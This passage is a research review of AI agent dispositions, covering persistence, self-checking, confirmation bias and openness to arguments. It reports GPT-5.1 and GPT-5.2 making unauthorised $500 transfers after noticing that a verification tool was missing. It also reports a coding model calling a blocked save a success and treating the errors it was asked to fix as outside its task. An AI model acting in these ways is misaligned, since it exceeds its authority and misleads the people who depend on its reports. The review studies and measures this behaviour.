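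We can't attribute the whole difference to persistence, because the modified instructions also gave advice about method, telling the agent to test every change and undo those that made things worse. The two harnesses differ in other ways too. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower in the modified harness than in the default one. Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated trial and error mostly helps models that are weaker at solving a task in one pass. A cleaner test would keep the harness the same and change only the instruction about when to submit.

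Restarting agents that quit also raises scores. Zheng and colleagues used recorded runs to calculate how agents would score if a harness started a fresh run whenever they stopped early, within the same time limit, and kept the best result. In this calculation, the average AutoLab score rose by 4.4 points and GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.4. The restarts made the combined system of model and harness more persistent without changing the models themselves.

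### Giving up on type errors

In an August 2026 experiment, researchers varied how large a job appeared and then the reward for doing part of it. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model that doesn't reason at length before acting, a small program containing type errors, which are places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. The model had to set up a check that blocks saving changes to the project's history while such errors remain, then fix the errors and save its work. The researchers varied the number of errors and ran the model 100 times at each level.

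| Type errors in the program | Runs that quit without saving | Runs that quit without attempting a repair | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

The model quit somewhat more often when there were more errors, but the number of errors had a larger effect on whether it tried to repair anything before quitting. It nearly always did with 10 errors and hardly ever did with 258. It never estimated how much work the repairs would take, so it seems to have reacted to the number of errors alone.

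The researchers then repeated the version with 258 errors and added a paragraph about grading. When told that only a complete solution would earn credit, the model began repairs and checked them with the error-finding program in 1 run out of 100. When told that credit would be proportional to the number of errors fixed, it did so in 41. The program, the tools and the model were the same in both cases, so an inability to start cannot explain at least 40 of the 99 runs without such repairs under all-or-nothing grading. No run fixed all 258 errors, so the experiment does not show that the model could have finished the job.

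The result also doesn't show that the model gave up too easily. Each run had a limit of 100 steps, too few to repair 258 errors. When only a complete solution earned credit, the chance of earning any was close to zero, so quitting was the right choice under the stopping rule. With partial credit, each repair earns something. A model with the same disposition could therefore quit under the first scoring method and keep working under the second.

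The partial-credit paragraph may also have clarified the task by defining the score as the share of errors fixed. In some of the runs where the model quit, it described the blocked save as a success and the existing errors as outside its task, although the instructions had asked it to fix them. Some of the 40 extra runs may therefore reflect a better understanding of the request and not a greater willingness to work. A third version that repeated the request to fix the errors without promising credit would help separate these explanations. The results also come from one model, and models that reason before acting might respond differently.

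### Working too long

An agent can also persist when it should stop or try something else. Dang, Just and Jia studied how training affects this in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (October 2026). They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's recorded work on computer tasks. Each copy saw the same records, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They then gave each copy eight attempts at every task in a benchmark.

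| | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Repairing an old Fortran program's build, out of 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A task in the text editor Vim, out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average steps on the Vim task | 28.3 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 23.1 |

Dang and colleagues describe too little persistence at 4,000 tokens, productive persistence at 12,000 and too much at 16,000. The Fortran task fits the idea that longer records teach a model to recover from errors, because its build always fails at first and the agent has to repair it. On a web-scraping task, the copy trained on the longest records often produced a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem. It solved that task five times out of eight, compared with eight out of eight for the copy trained on 8,000 tokens.

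The Vim task fits the progression less well. Dang and colleagues use it as an example of excess persistence because the copy trained on 16,000 tokens took more steps than the one trained on 8,000 and succeeded less often. But the copy trained on 4,000 tokens, which was supposed to give up too soon, took the most steps of all. They acknowledge that with only eight attempts, a difference of one or two successes could be chance. The larger problem is that longer records show a model both that it should continue after an error and how to repair one, so the training changed ability and persistence together.

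*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, March 2026) offers a clearer case of persistence that ability doesn't explain. The study compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions and guessed the order of its two or four ingredients. The recipes never changed, and no potion had more than 24 possible orders. At the end, a surprise test covered all six potions.

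| | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn | Correct during free choice | Correct on the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated their choices equally often but for different reasons. GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept brewing that potion, so it succeeded on nearly every turn but learned little about the other potions. This is sensible if the aim is to succeed on each turn, but not if it is to learn. Claude kept choosing a potion it couldn't make. It could still have succeeded, because systematic guessing would have found any recipe within 24 turns, but its success rate stayed about as low as random guessing would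 produce.

When Molinaro and colleagues replaced potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, Claude's success rate rose from 7% to 45%, while its rate of repeating a choice barely changed, from 93% to 96%. This is what one would expect if the tendency to stay with one goal is separate from ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

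In the potion game, Claude stuck to its goal but, unlike many people, rarely searched for the recipe in a systematic order. Persistence alone helped little, just as grit did not improve people's estimates.

### Stopping when a task should not go ahead

Sometimes an agent should stop because continuing would produce a wrong or harmful result. How often agents do this depends heavily on their instructions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated jobs whose instructions left out important details. When the prompt only mentioned that quitting was possible, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of the jobs and GPT-5 quit 0.7%. When the prompt listed situations in which the agent must quit, the figures rose to 72% and 12%.

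Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the low quit rates under the milder prompt to a "compulsion to act". GPT-5's low rate may also partly reflect ability, because under the stopping rule, an agent that can usually find a safe way to finish has less reason to quit. When the prompt didn't mention quitting, GPT-5's work received a safety rating of 1.8 out of 3, compared with 1.0 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should do the job. The other task differs in a single detail that makes the job wrong to carry out, such as a missing tool or two records that contradict each other, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts fails every pair, as does one that always refuses.

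The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Gemini did the job correctly in 90.5% of the cases where it should have acted, but held back in only 65.4% of the cases where it should not have. Claude did the job correctly less often (76.5%) but held back more often (79.0%). The averages across all the models were 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for holding back.

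To separate restraint from the ability to do the job, Liu and colleagues also calculated how often a model held back when it had completed the other version of the pair. The median model still failed to hold back in 41% of these pairs. Within each model, success on one version of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other (average correlation −0.10). This suggests that holding back is not just a product of general ability. However, each model attempted each task only once, and chance differences between attempts would push the correlation towards zero even if the two were related.

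Holding back also requires the agent to notice that something is wrong, which is a skill. In tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned the relevant information, so the agent may not have recognised what the information meant. The clearest evidence of a tendency to carry on regardless comes from runs in which the agent did recognise the problem. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying payments was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of $500 anyway.

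## Checking: the skill of finding errors and the tendency to look

A model checking its own work can notice a problem without acting on it, as happened in the unauthorised transfers. A model that submits a wrong answer may never have rechecked it, may have rechecked it and found nothing suspicious, or may have had some doubt but not enough to report an error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study tasks such as spotting a faint light, distinguishes a failure to notice errors from a reluctance to report them.

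### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an evaluator shows a model a mixture of right and wrong answers and asks it to flag the wrong ones. The hit rate H is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right answers it flags. Two numbers follow from these rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells wrong answers from right ones. It is 0 if the model flags both equally often. The criterion, c, measures how strong the evidence of an error must be before the model flags an answer. It is positive if the model tends not to flag answers and negative if it tends to flag them.

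| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (H) | 80% | 50% |
| Right answers flagged (F) | 30% | 8.6% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0 |
| z(F) | −0.52 | −1.37 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.16 | 0.68 |

Model A catches more errors than model B because it flags answers on weaker suspicion, not because it is better at recognising them. In this report's terms, d′ describes a capability and c a propensity.

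Either model could have the higher accuracy score, depending on how many answers are wrong. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, A judges 75 correctly and B about 71. If only 10 are wrong, A judges 71 correctly and B about 87, because A marks so many correct answers as wrong.

The best criterion therefore depends on how common errors are and how bad they are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with people checking AI-assisted work, gives the best criterion as ln β / d′, where β is the ratio of right to wrong answers multiplied by the ratio of the stakes on right answers to the stakes on wrong ones. If 10% of answers are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, β is 9 and the best c for either model is about 1.6, so both flag too readily. If a missed error is nine times as bad, β is 1 and the best c is 0, which is close to A's.

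### What the method assumes

The formulas assume that every answer produces some amount of suspicion and that the model flags the answer when that suspicion exceeds a threshold. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) states the same assumptions for a memory task. For checking, suspicion follows one bell curve for wrong answers and another for right ones, with the same spread and with centres d′ apart. If suspicion varied more for wrong answers than for right ones, moving the threshold alone would change the calculated d′.

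On a small test, a model can have a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers, so a model that flags none of 20 right answers gets a rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

The method is most useful if changing a model's willingness to flag changes the criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d′). *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by asking models whether an AI had written a text, after telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the models gave nearly the same answer to every text whatever the stated share. In the other 48, the criterion moved towards answering "AI". Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, though the change was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. The separation is good but not perfect, and the criterion depends on both the model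 and the prompt.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 44 open models deciding whether to act, for example whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size. The criterion depended less on size, and two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had criteria on opposite sides of zero. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, shifted the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion.

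These results support treating the criterion as a separate property, but not yet as a general trait. In four of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues examined further, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". A model's criterion on their questions also did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks. A model's caution on one test of checking may likewise be a poor predictor of its caution on another.

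### Models checking their own answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model had answered 75.5% correctly. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it flagged only about a third of its errors. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than models A and B did (d′ = 1.67), but it was far more reluctant than either to flag an answer (c = 1.34, with flagging as the response).

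If missed errors and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion for this model would be about 0.67. It would then flag roughly 56% of its errors and 7% of its right answers. The share of answers it classified correctly would rise only from about 82% to 84%, because most of its answers were right. The change would matter much more to a user who cares mainly about catching errors.

Both numbers also depend on which errors the model is checking. When Kumaran and colleagues substituted wrong answers that the model had not written, d′ rose to 2.57 for the hardest to reject and 5.08 for unrelated ones, and the model became less reluctant to flag errors. A model's own errors are probably harder to spot because the gap in knowledge that caused an error also keeps the model from recognizing it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models that judged wrong answers to questions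 about medical images. Each model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after adjustment for its general leniency. Tests that use errors from other sources may therefore overstate how well a model checks its own.

Some prompts improve the skill of finding errors. With one method in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote separate questions about each fact or step in a solution, answered them without seeing the solution, and then compared their answers with it. The share of errors they caught rose from 55% to 59% with no increase in false alarms, so their sensitivity increased. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that changing the prompt affects only the tendency to check.

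A model can find an error and still fail to correct it. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, compared with 27% of those it had approved. Its new answers were right only about 28% to 40% of the time, whether it had flagged or approved the original.

### Whether the model looks at all

Signal detection theory describes what happens once a model checks its work, so evaluators also need to know how often it checks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks. To determine whether a solution was right before the agent checked it, they rebuilt the computer's state from when the agent first had a complete solution and ran the official tests on it.

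The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, but detected only 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. Multiplying the three rates gives the chance that a wrong solution is eventually put right:

0.995 × 0.614 × 0.494 ≈ 0.30

Checking every solution would leave this figure at about 30%. If the missed errors were as easy to repair as the detected ones, perfect detection would raise it to 49%. The agents approved about 90% of their correct solutions, so their average rates imply a d′ of roughly 1.6 and a c of roughly 0.5. They were somewhat biased against reporting errors, and they also had trouble telling many wrong solutions from correct ones.

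All ten agents checked in at least 98% of cases, so how often an agent checks cannot explain much about its success here. The agents ran in the same harness, which may have encouraged checking. Repair rates varied from 24% to 76% and correlated at 0.98 with final accuracy, partly because every successful repair also counts as a solved task.

### Reflection tests as early evidence

Before researchers could observe agents working on tasks, some looked for unchecked answers using puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave new versions of these puzzles to successive OpenAI models. As the models before ChatGPT grew larger, they increasingly gave the tempting answer, as people do. The ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped them from writing out their reasoning, so they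 could avoid the tempting answer without any visible check.

The original puzzles are a poor test of language models because their answers are widely available online, so a model that correctly prices the ball at 5 cents may have memorised the answer. Changing the numbers makes this less likely but keeps the familiar wording. A better control changes the puzzle so that the intuitive answer is correct. If a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents, and a model that answers "5 cents" has matched the familiar pattern instead of solving the puzzle it was given.

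The puzzles are also too easy to show which current models check their work. In *Mid-Think* (2026), Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from 2025, solved 94% of the competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark.

### Making a model look again

A more direct approach is to make the same model reconsider and see what changes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or as the start of the model's own reply. The error was identical in both cases. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

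blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error / success after the user's error)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced it by 89%. Since the word does not indicate where the error is or how to fix it, this is good evidence that the models could have corrected many of these errors but did not.

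The errors were planted, though, and a model usually knows enough to correct a mistake it would not have made. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may have been able to catch some of the others, but the experiment gives no evidence of this. The 14 models also answer without extended reasoning, and newer reasoning models are trained on far more examples of self-correction.

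The blind spot also measures only what happens after errors. A word that makes a model doubt everything would reduce the blind spot but also make the model abandon right answers. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that adding "Wait" lowered the accuracy of otherwise intact versions of one model by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and by 9.3 points in one case. The study also used "Wait" to test whether a model damaged by further training was merely stopping too soon. The word removed 41% of the extra loss after one kind of training and only 6.5% after another, so most of the damage had another cause.

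Researchers also make reasoning longer through budget forcing, which means repeatedly blocking the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adding "Wait" instead (*Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), this helped a small model modestly on mathematics but hurt it on a science benchmark. After the first few rounds, the model rarely changed its answer and often repeated itself.

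By contrast, the same Qwen3-14B model in *Mid-Think* improved from 86% to 94% as it was allowed more reasoning, while its responses became over five times as long and its total count of "wait" rose from 329 to more than 59,000. The gain may have come from working more carefully towards a first answer, not from checking afterwards. *First Try Matters* (2025) supports this reading. When eight reasoning models continued after reaching an answer, they mostly confirmed it, and usually less than 2% of these reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. That figure includes reflections on answers that were already right, so it understates how often models fix their errors.

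Responses in which a model reconsiders can be less accurate on average even if telling it to reconsider improves accuracy. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million responses from small models. The models changed their approach midway in about 6% of them, and those responses were generally less accurate. But telling a model to reconsider after it had shown high uncertainty raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 8.4 points. A likely reason is that models change their approach on their own mostly when they are already struggling. The instruction also gave the model a second attempt, so better checking may not account for the whole gain.

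All these prompts leave the model's parameters unchanged. They most directly change its tendency to continue or look again, but they can also affect how well it solves the problem, because writing more text lets it do more work.

### Training the habit and training the skill

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's existing habits affect what it gains from reinforcement learning, here meaning training that rewards correct answers. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models' scores were low at first, but training raised Qwen's to about 60% and Llama's to about 30%.

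Before reinforcement learning, Qwen verified its results and backtracked from failed attempts much more often than Llama. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these behaviours, it did about as well as Qwen after reinforcement learning. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, but Llama scored only 30% to 35% when the examples contained empty reasoning of the same length.

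The first round of training therefore mainly changed a habit, and reinforcement learning then turned that habit into greater skill at the game. The examples may also have taught some skill, since a solution with a wrong final answer can still demonstrate how to check a sum. Counting written checks can also mislead. Qwen later stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so a count of the remarks would suggest that it had stopped checking.

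Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate habit from skill inside the model. They compared base models, which had not yet learned to reason at length, with versions that had. For each pair they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model determined when to steer it towards a behaviour such as verifying a result or backtracking. If the base model already has the skills and lacks only the timing, the hybrid should perform nearly as well as the reasoning model.

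For models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap on three mathematics benchmarks. Steering at random places closed 28% of the gap for one model and lowered accuracy for another, so the timing mattered. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models when to use existing skills, while imitation also teaches new ones.

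Habit explains much of what reinforcement learning added in these experiments, but less on harder problems than on average. On the two harder benchmarks, the hybrids closed only 49% to 60% of the gap for the 7B and 32B models trained by reinforcement learning, which leaves a large share unexplained. The low figure for imitation could also mean that the steering method failed to reproduce skills the base models had.

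Training can also target the skill of judging answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded some copies of three small Qwen models for solving mathematics problems and others only for judging whether their own solutions were right. They then tested how accurately each copy judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
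|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 46% | 46% | 62% |
| 3B | 60% | 55% | 66% |
| 7B | 64% | 69% | 70% |

Training models to judge improved their judgement in every case, while training them to solve problems improved it only in the largest model, by almost as much. Accuracy alone cannot show whether d′ rose or c moved to a better value. But the copies trained to judge also recovered more often when the researchers planted mistakes in their reasoning, which suggests that their skill improved. They solved problems about as well as the copies trained to solve them, and the 7B copy used only a quarter as much text, so the training changed habit as well as skill.

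Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair other models' first solutions, then trained those models to imitate it. Success on the command-line tasks rose by 10 to 17 points. Agents on this benchmark already checked almost everything, so the gain probably came mainly from skill. Part of that skill was in solving the tasks rather than checking, because the models' first solutions also improved, by 5.5 points on average.

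### Looking for evidence against a guess

When a model is trying to find a rule, checking means choosing a test that could prove its current guess wrong. Peter Wason, who devised the card problem, studied this in 1960 by telling 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They proposed other triples and learned whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but people often guessed something narrower and tested only triples that fitted their guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned the task into a game for language models, with various rules and up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model states a guess and then proposes a triple.

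Jhaveri and colleagues measure confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that contradict the current guess by the number that fit it. If the guess is "even numbers rising by two", then 8, 10, 12 fits and 1, 2, 3 contradicts it. A higher ratio means less bias. The ratio measures attempts at disproof imperfectly, because a test that fits a guess can also disprove it if the guess is too broad. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers" would discover the mistake by testing 1, 2, 3. The researchers accept this limitation because most of their hidden rules are broad.

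They also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" is an instruction to pick a property of the last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. "Dual goal" is an instruction to discover two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. The table shows simple averages of the published results for five models that answered directly and six that wrote out reasoning first. Three Qwen3 models appear in both groups.

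| Prompt | Direct: games solved | Direct: ratio | Reasoning: games solved | Reasoning: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 0.44 | 42% | 0.30 |
| Think in opposites | 25% | 0.50 | 55% | 0.46 |
| Dual goal | 13% | 0.46 | 57% | 0.65 |

Within each group, models with higher ratios solved significantly more games. Under the ordinary prompt alone, the correlation between ratio and success, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.90 for the six reasoning models. It falls to about 0.59 without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest ratio and the most success. Across all eleven models it is about 0.32. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B solved more games (41%, up from 33%) although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Greater ability can evidently outweigh a worse habit, and the correlations do not control for ability.

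The experiments with prompts are better evidence that the habit matters, because they compare each model with itself. But the ratio may not explain the whole improvement. With the "opposites" prompt, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 59% of games instead of 50%, though its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. The prompt may also have led models to run more varied or informative tests.

Both prompts significantly helped the reasoning models. For the models that answered directly, neither prompt significantly changed the ratio, though "opposites" raised success slightly and "dual goal" lowered it. One plausible reason is that a model needs space to work through the advice, since it has to identify a property, work out its opposite and build a triple with that opposite property. "Dual goal" adds the work of stating a second rule. Under the ordinary prompt, the direct models wrote about 7 to 14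 tokens per turn, little more than the triple itself, while the reasoning models for which figures are available wrote roughly 1,000 to 1,800. Letting the direct models write a few lines of working before each test would show whether lack of space is the cause. If so, the instruction to seek contrary evidence changes a habit only in models that have enough space to follow it.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on tests that it had proposed itself under the "opposites" prompt, but left the prompt out. The trained model solved more games without being told to think in opposites. It also got better at a different puzzle, finding which objects switch on a machine. On a set of hard mathematics problems with up to five retries, it solved 60%, up from 33% before the training. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant gain in mathematics. Because the training examples came from the model itself,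 they probably taught it a habit more than new knowledge. In the mathematics test, however, the researchers told the model whenever its answer was wrong, so it did not have to find out that it had made an error, and the gain was in trying a different approach.

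## Open-mindedness: what models say about themselves and what they do

In Wason's number game, a model has to look for evidence against its own guess. More often, a model encounters contrary evidence without looking for it, in a user's reply or a document it has retrieved. An open-minded model should weigh that evidence fairly. Some researchers measure this disposition with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Others present arguments and count how often a model changes its position.

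### Human questionnaires for models

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a large collection of psychological and economic tests. These included a version of the actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale and the Critical Thinking Disposition Scale, which covers openness to new ideas and care in evaluating evidence. The researchers asked each model to "act like a participant in this survey" and converted its answers to scores from 0 to 1. The table compares six models and the human average on both questionnaires and three of the reasoning tests.

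| | AOT | Critical thinking | Defeasible reasoning | Causal reasoning | Abstract card problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| o1 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
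| Qwen-32B trained on R1's outputs | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Five of the six AOT scores are between 0.71 and 0.73, almost exactly at the human average. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 have the same AOT score but very different results in causal reasoning. Of all the reasoning tests, the closest to open-mindedness is defeasible reasoning, which means withdrawing a conclusion when new information undermines it. The model with the highest scores on both questionnaires got only one of six questions right on that test.

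Zhou and colleagues correlate whole domains of rationality with each other, but they don't correlate the disposition scores with the reasoning tests. In their published figures, scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlate at about 0.10 with the average of seven reasoning tests, and critical thinking scores at about −0.07. With six models, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.8 to 0.8, so a relation is still possible. But a scale on which nearly every model gets the same score is unlikely to predict which of them reasons well.

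Because the prompt asks the model to act like a survey participant, the model may be describing a plausible human respondent rather than its own habits.

### Counting changes of stance

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measures open-mindedness by behaviour. Its benchmark covers 107 disputed issues in the United States, from gun control to whether golf is a sport, with about a thousand human-written arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Each model first chooses a side without reading any arguments, then chooses again after reading arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture, or equal numbers for both sides. The questions are neutrally worded, and each model answers every version many times.

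For each issue, the score is

100/9 × sum of w × |p − p₀| × f

Here p₀ is the share of answers in favour without arguments, and p is the share with a particular set of arguments. The factor f is 1 if the model's most common answer changed and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 3 for a balanced set, 2 for each three-to-one set and 1 for each one-sided set. Suppose 67% of a model's answers favour a proposal at first, and 14% do after the model reads three arguments against and one in favour. The most common answer has changed, so f is 1 and this set adds 0.53 × 2 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score.

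A model would have to behave strangely to reach the top of the scale. A model that always favours a proposal at first, always adopts the side with more arguments, and keeps its view when the arguments balance scores 33. To score 100, it would have to turn against the proposal even after reading only arguments in favour.

Triedman and Shmatikov tested five models on all 107 issues, and scores ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. They also tested nine models on the ten issues that most divided those five. Grok 3 scored highest at 10.6, 39% above the median of 7.6, and Grok 3 mini scored lowest at 5.7. Scores are low partly because many first answers were lopsided. In 39% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers without arguments took the same side.

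Claude Opus 4's lead on the full set may be partly due to its refusals. When the prompt contained no arguments, it declined to take a side on gun control in 83% of its responses, and on 19 issues it declined more than 30% of the time. The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. When a model stops refusing, the share of its responses in favour changes even if its position hasn't.

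What a model says it believes is also only part of its behaviour. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), persuasion with relevant facts shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs in 72.7% of cases. The choice of persuasion technique affected models' stated beliefs, but for some models it had little effect on what they then did.

### What a change of stance mixes together

A model may change its stance because it weighs evidence fairly, because it defers to whoever is talking, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. MillStone's questions are neutral, so the model has no user opinion to defer to, but it may still tend to adopt whatever the prompt contains, and nobody rated the quality of the arguments.

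When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, the model opposed it every time. When they added a single argument in its favour, opposition fell to 6.7%. That argument may have been excellent, or the model may have given it far too much weight. Triedman and Shmatikov do not treat a higher score as better, and they write that it fundamentally "measures susceptibility to opinion manipulation".

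Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, treat much the same behaviour as a fault. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions, then showed each model an argument for a wrong option on the questions it had answered correctly. The prompt contained no user disagreement. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Every change on this test is an error, so a model that never changed its mind would score perfectly.

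Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both studies tested. It gave up nearly all its correct answers in *Who Flips?*, yet it had the second-lowest of nine scores on MillStone's most divisive issues. The tasks and scoring differ in many ways, but a model with a stable level of openness to arguments should not look so different in the two studies.

### A control for argument quality

In a better test, an evaluator would challenge a position the model holds with either a strong or a weak argument for the same alternative, matched in length, tone and source. The measures used for checking apply here too. Changing position after a strong argument counts as a hit, and changing after a weak one counts as a false alarm. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the model distinguishes strong arguments from weak ones, and the criterion (c) measures how reluctant it is to change position. The models below are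 invented.

| | Changes after a strong argument | Changes after a weak argument | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that weighs arguments | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Model that usually yields | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Model that usually resists | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 |

An evaluation has to compare responses to strong and weak arguments to identify the first model. If it used only strong arguments, the yielding model would seem the most open-minded, and if it used only weak ones, the resistant model would seem the most sensible.

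Two additions would separate the remaining causes. The first is to present the same argument as coming from the user and from an unnamed source. If it works better when it comes from the user, the gap is due to deference. The second is to have the model rate the argument in a separate conversation. If the model rates it as weak but yields to it anyway, poor judgement cannot be the whole explanation. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi, in which models often gave way to counterarguments in conversation although they could pick out the correct response when they saw both side by side.

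Several studies cover parts of this design. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models' political stances shifted towards whatever arguments the researchers supplied, and Nikeghbal and colleagues cite it as evidence that stronger arguments shift models' stances further. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Saadat and Nemzer that distinguishes justified revisions from unjustified ones. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that a prompt that made Claude Sonnet less responsive to slanted questions had not made it stubborn, since the model still shifted in the direction of genuine evidence for or against a claim. That experiment varied the direction of the evidence but not its quality.

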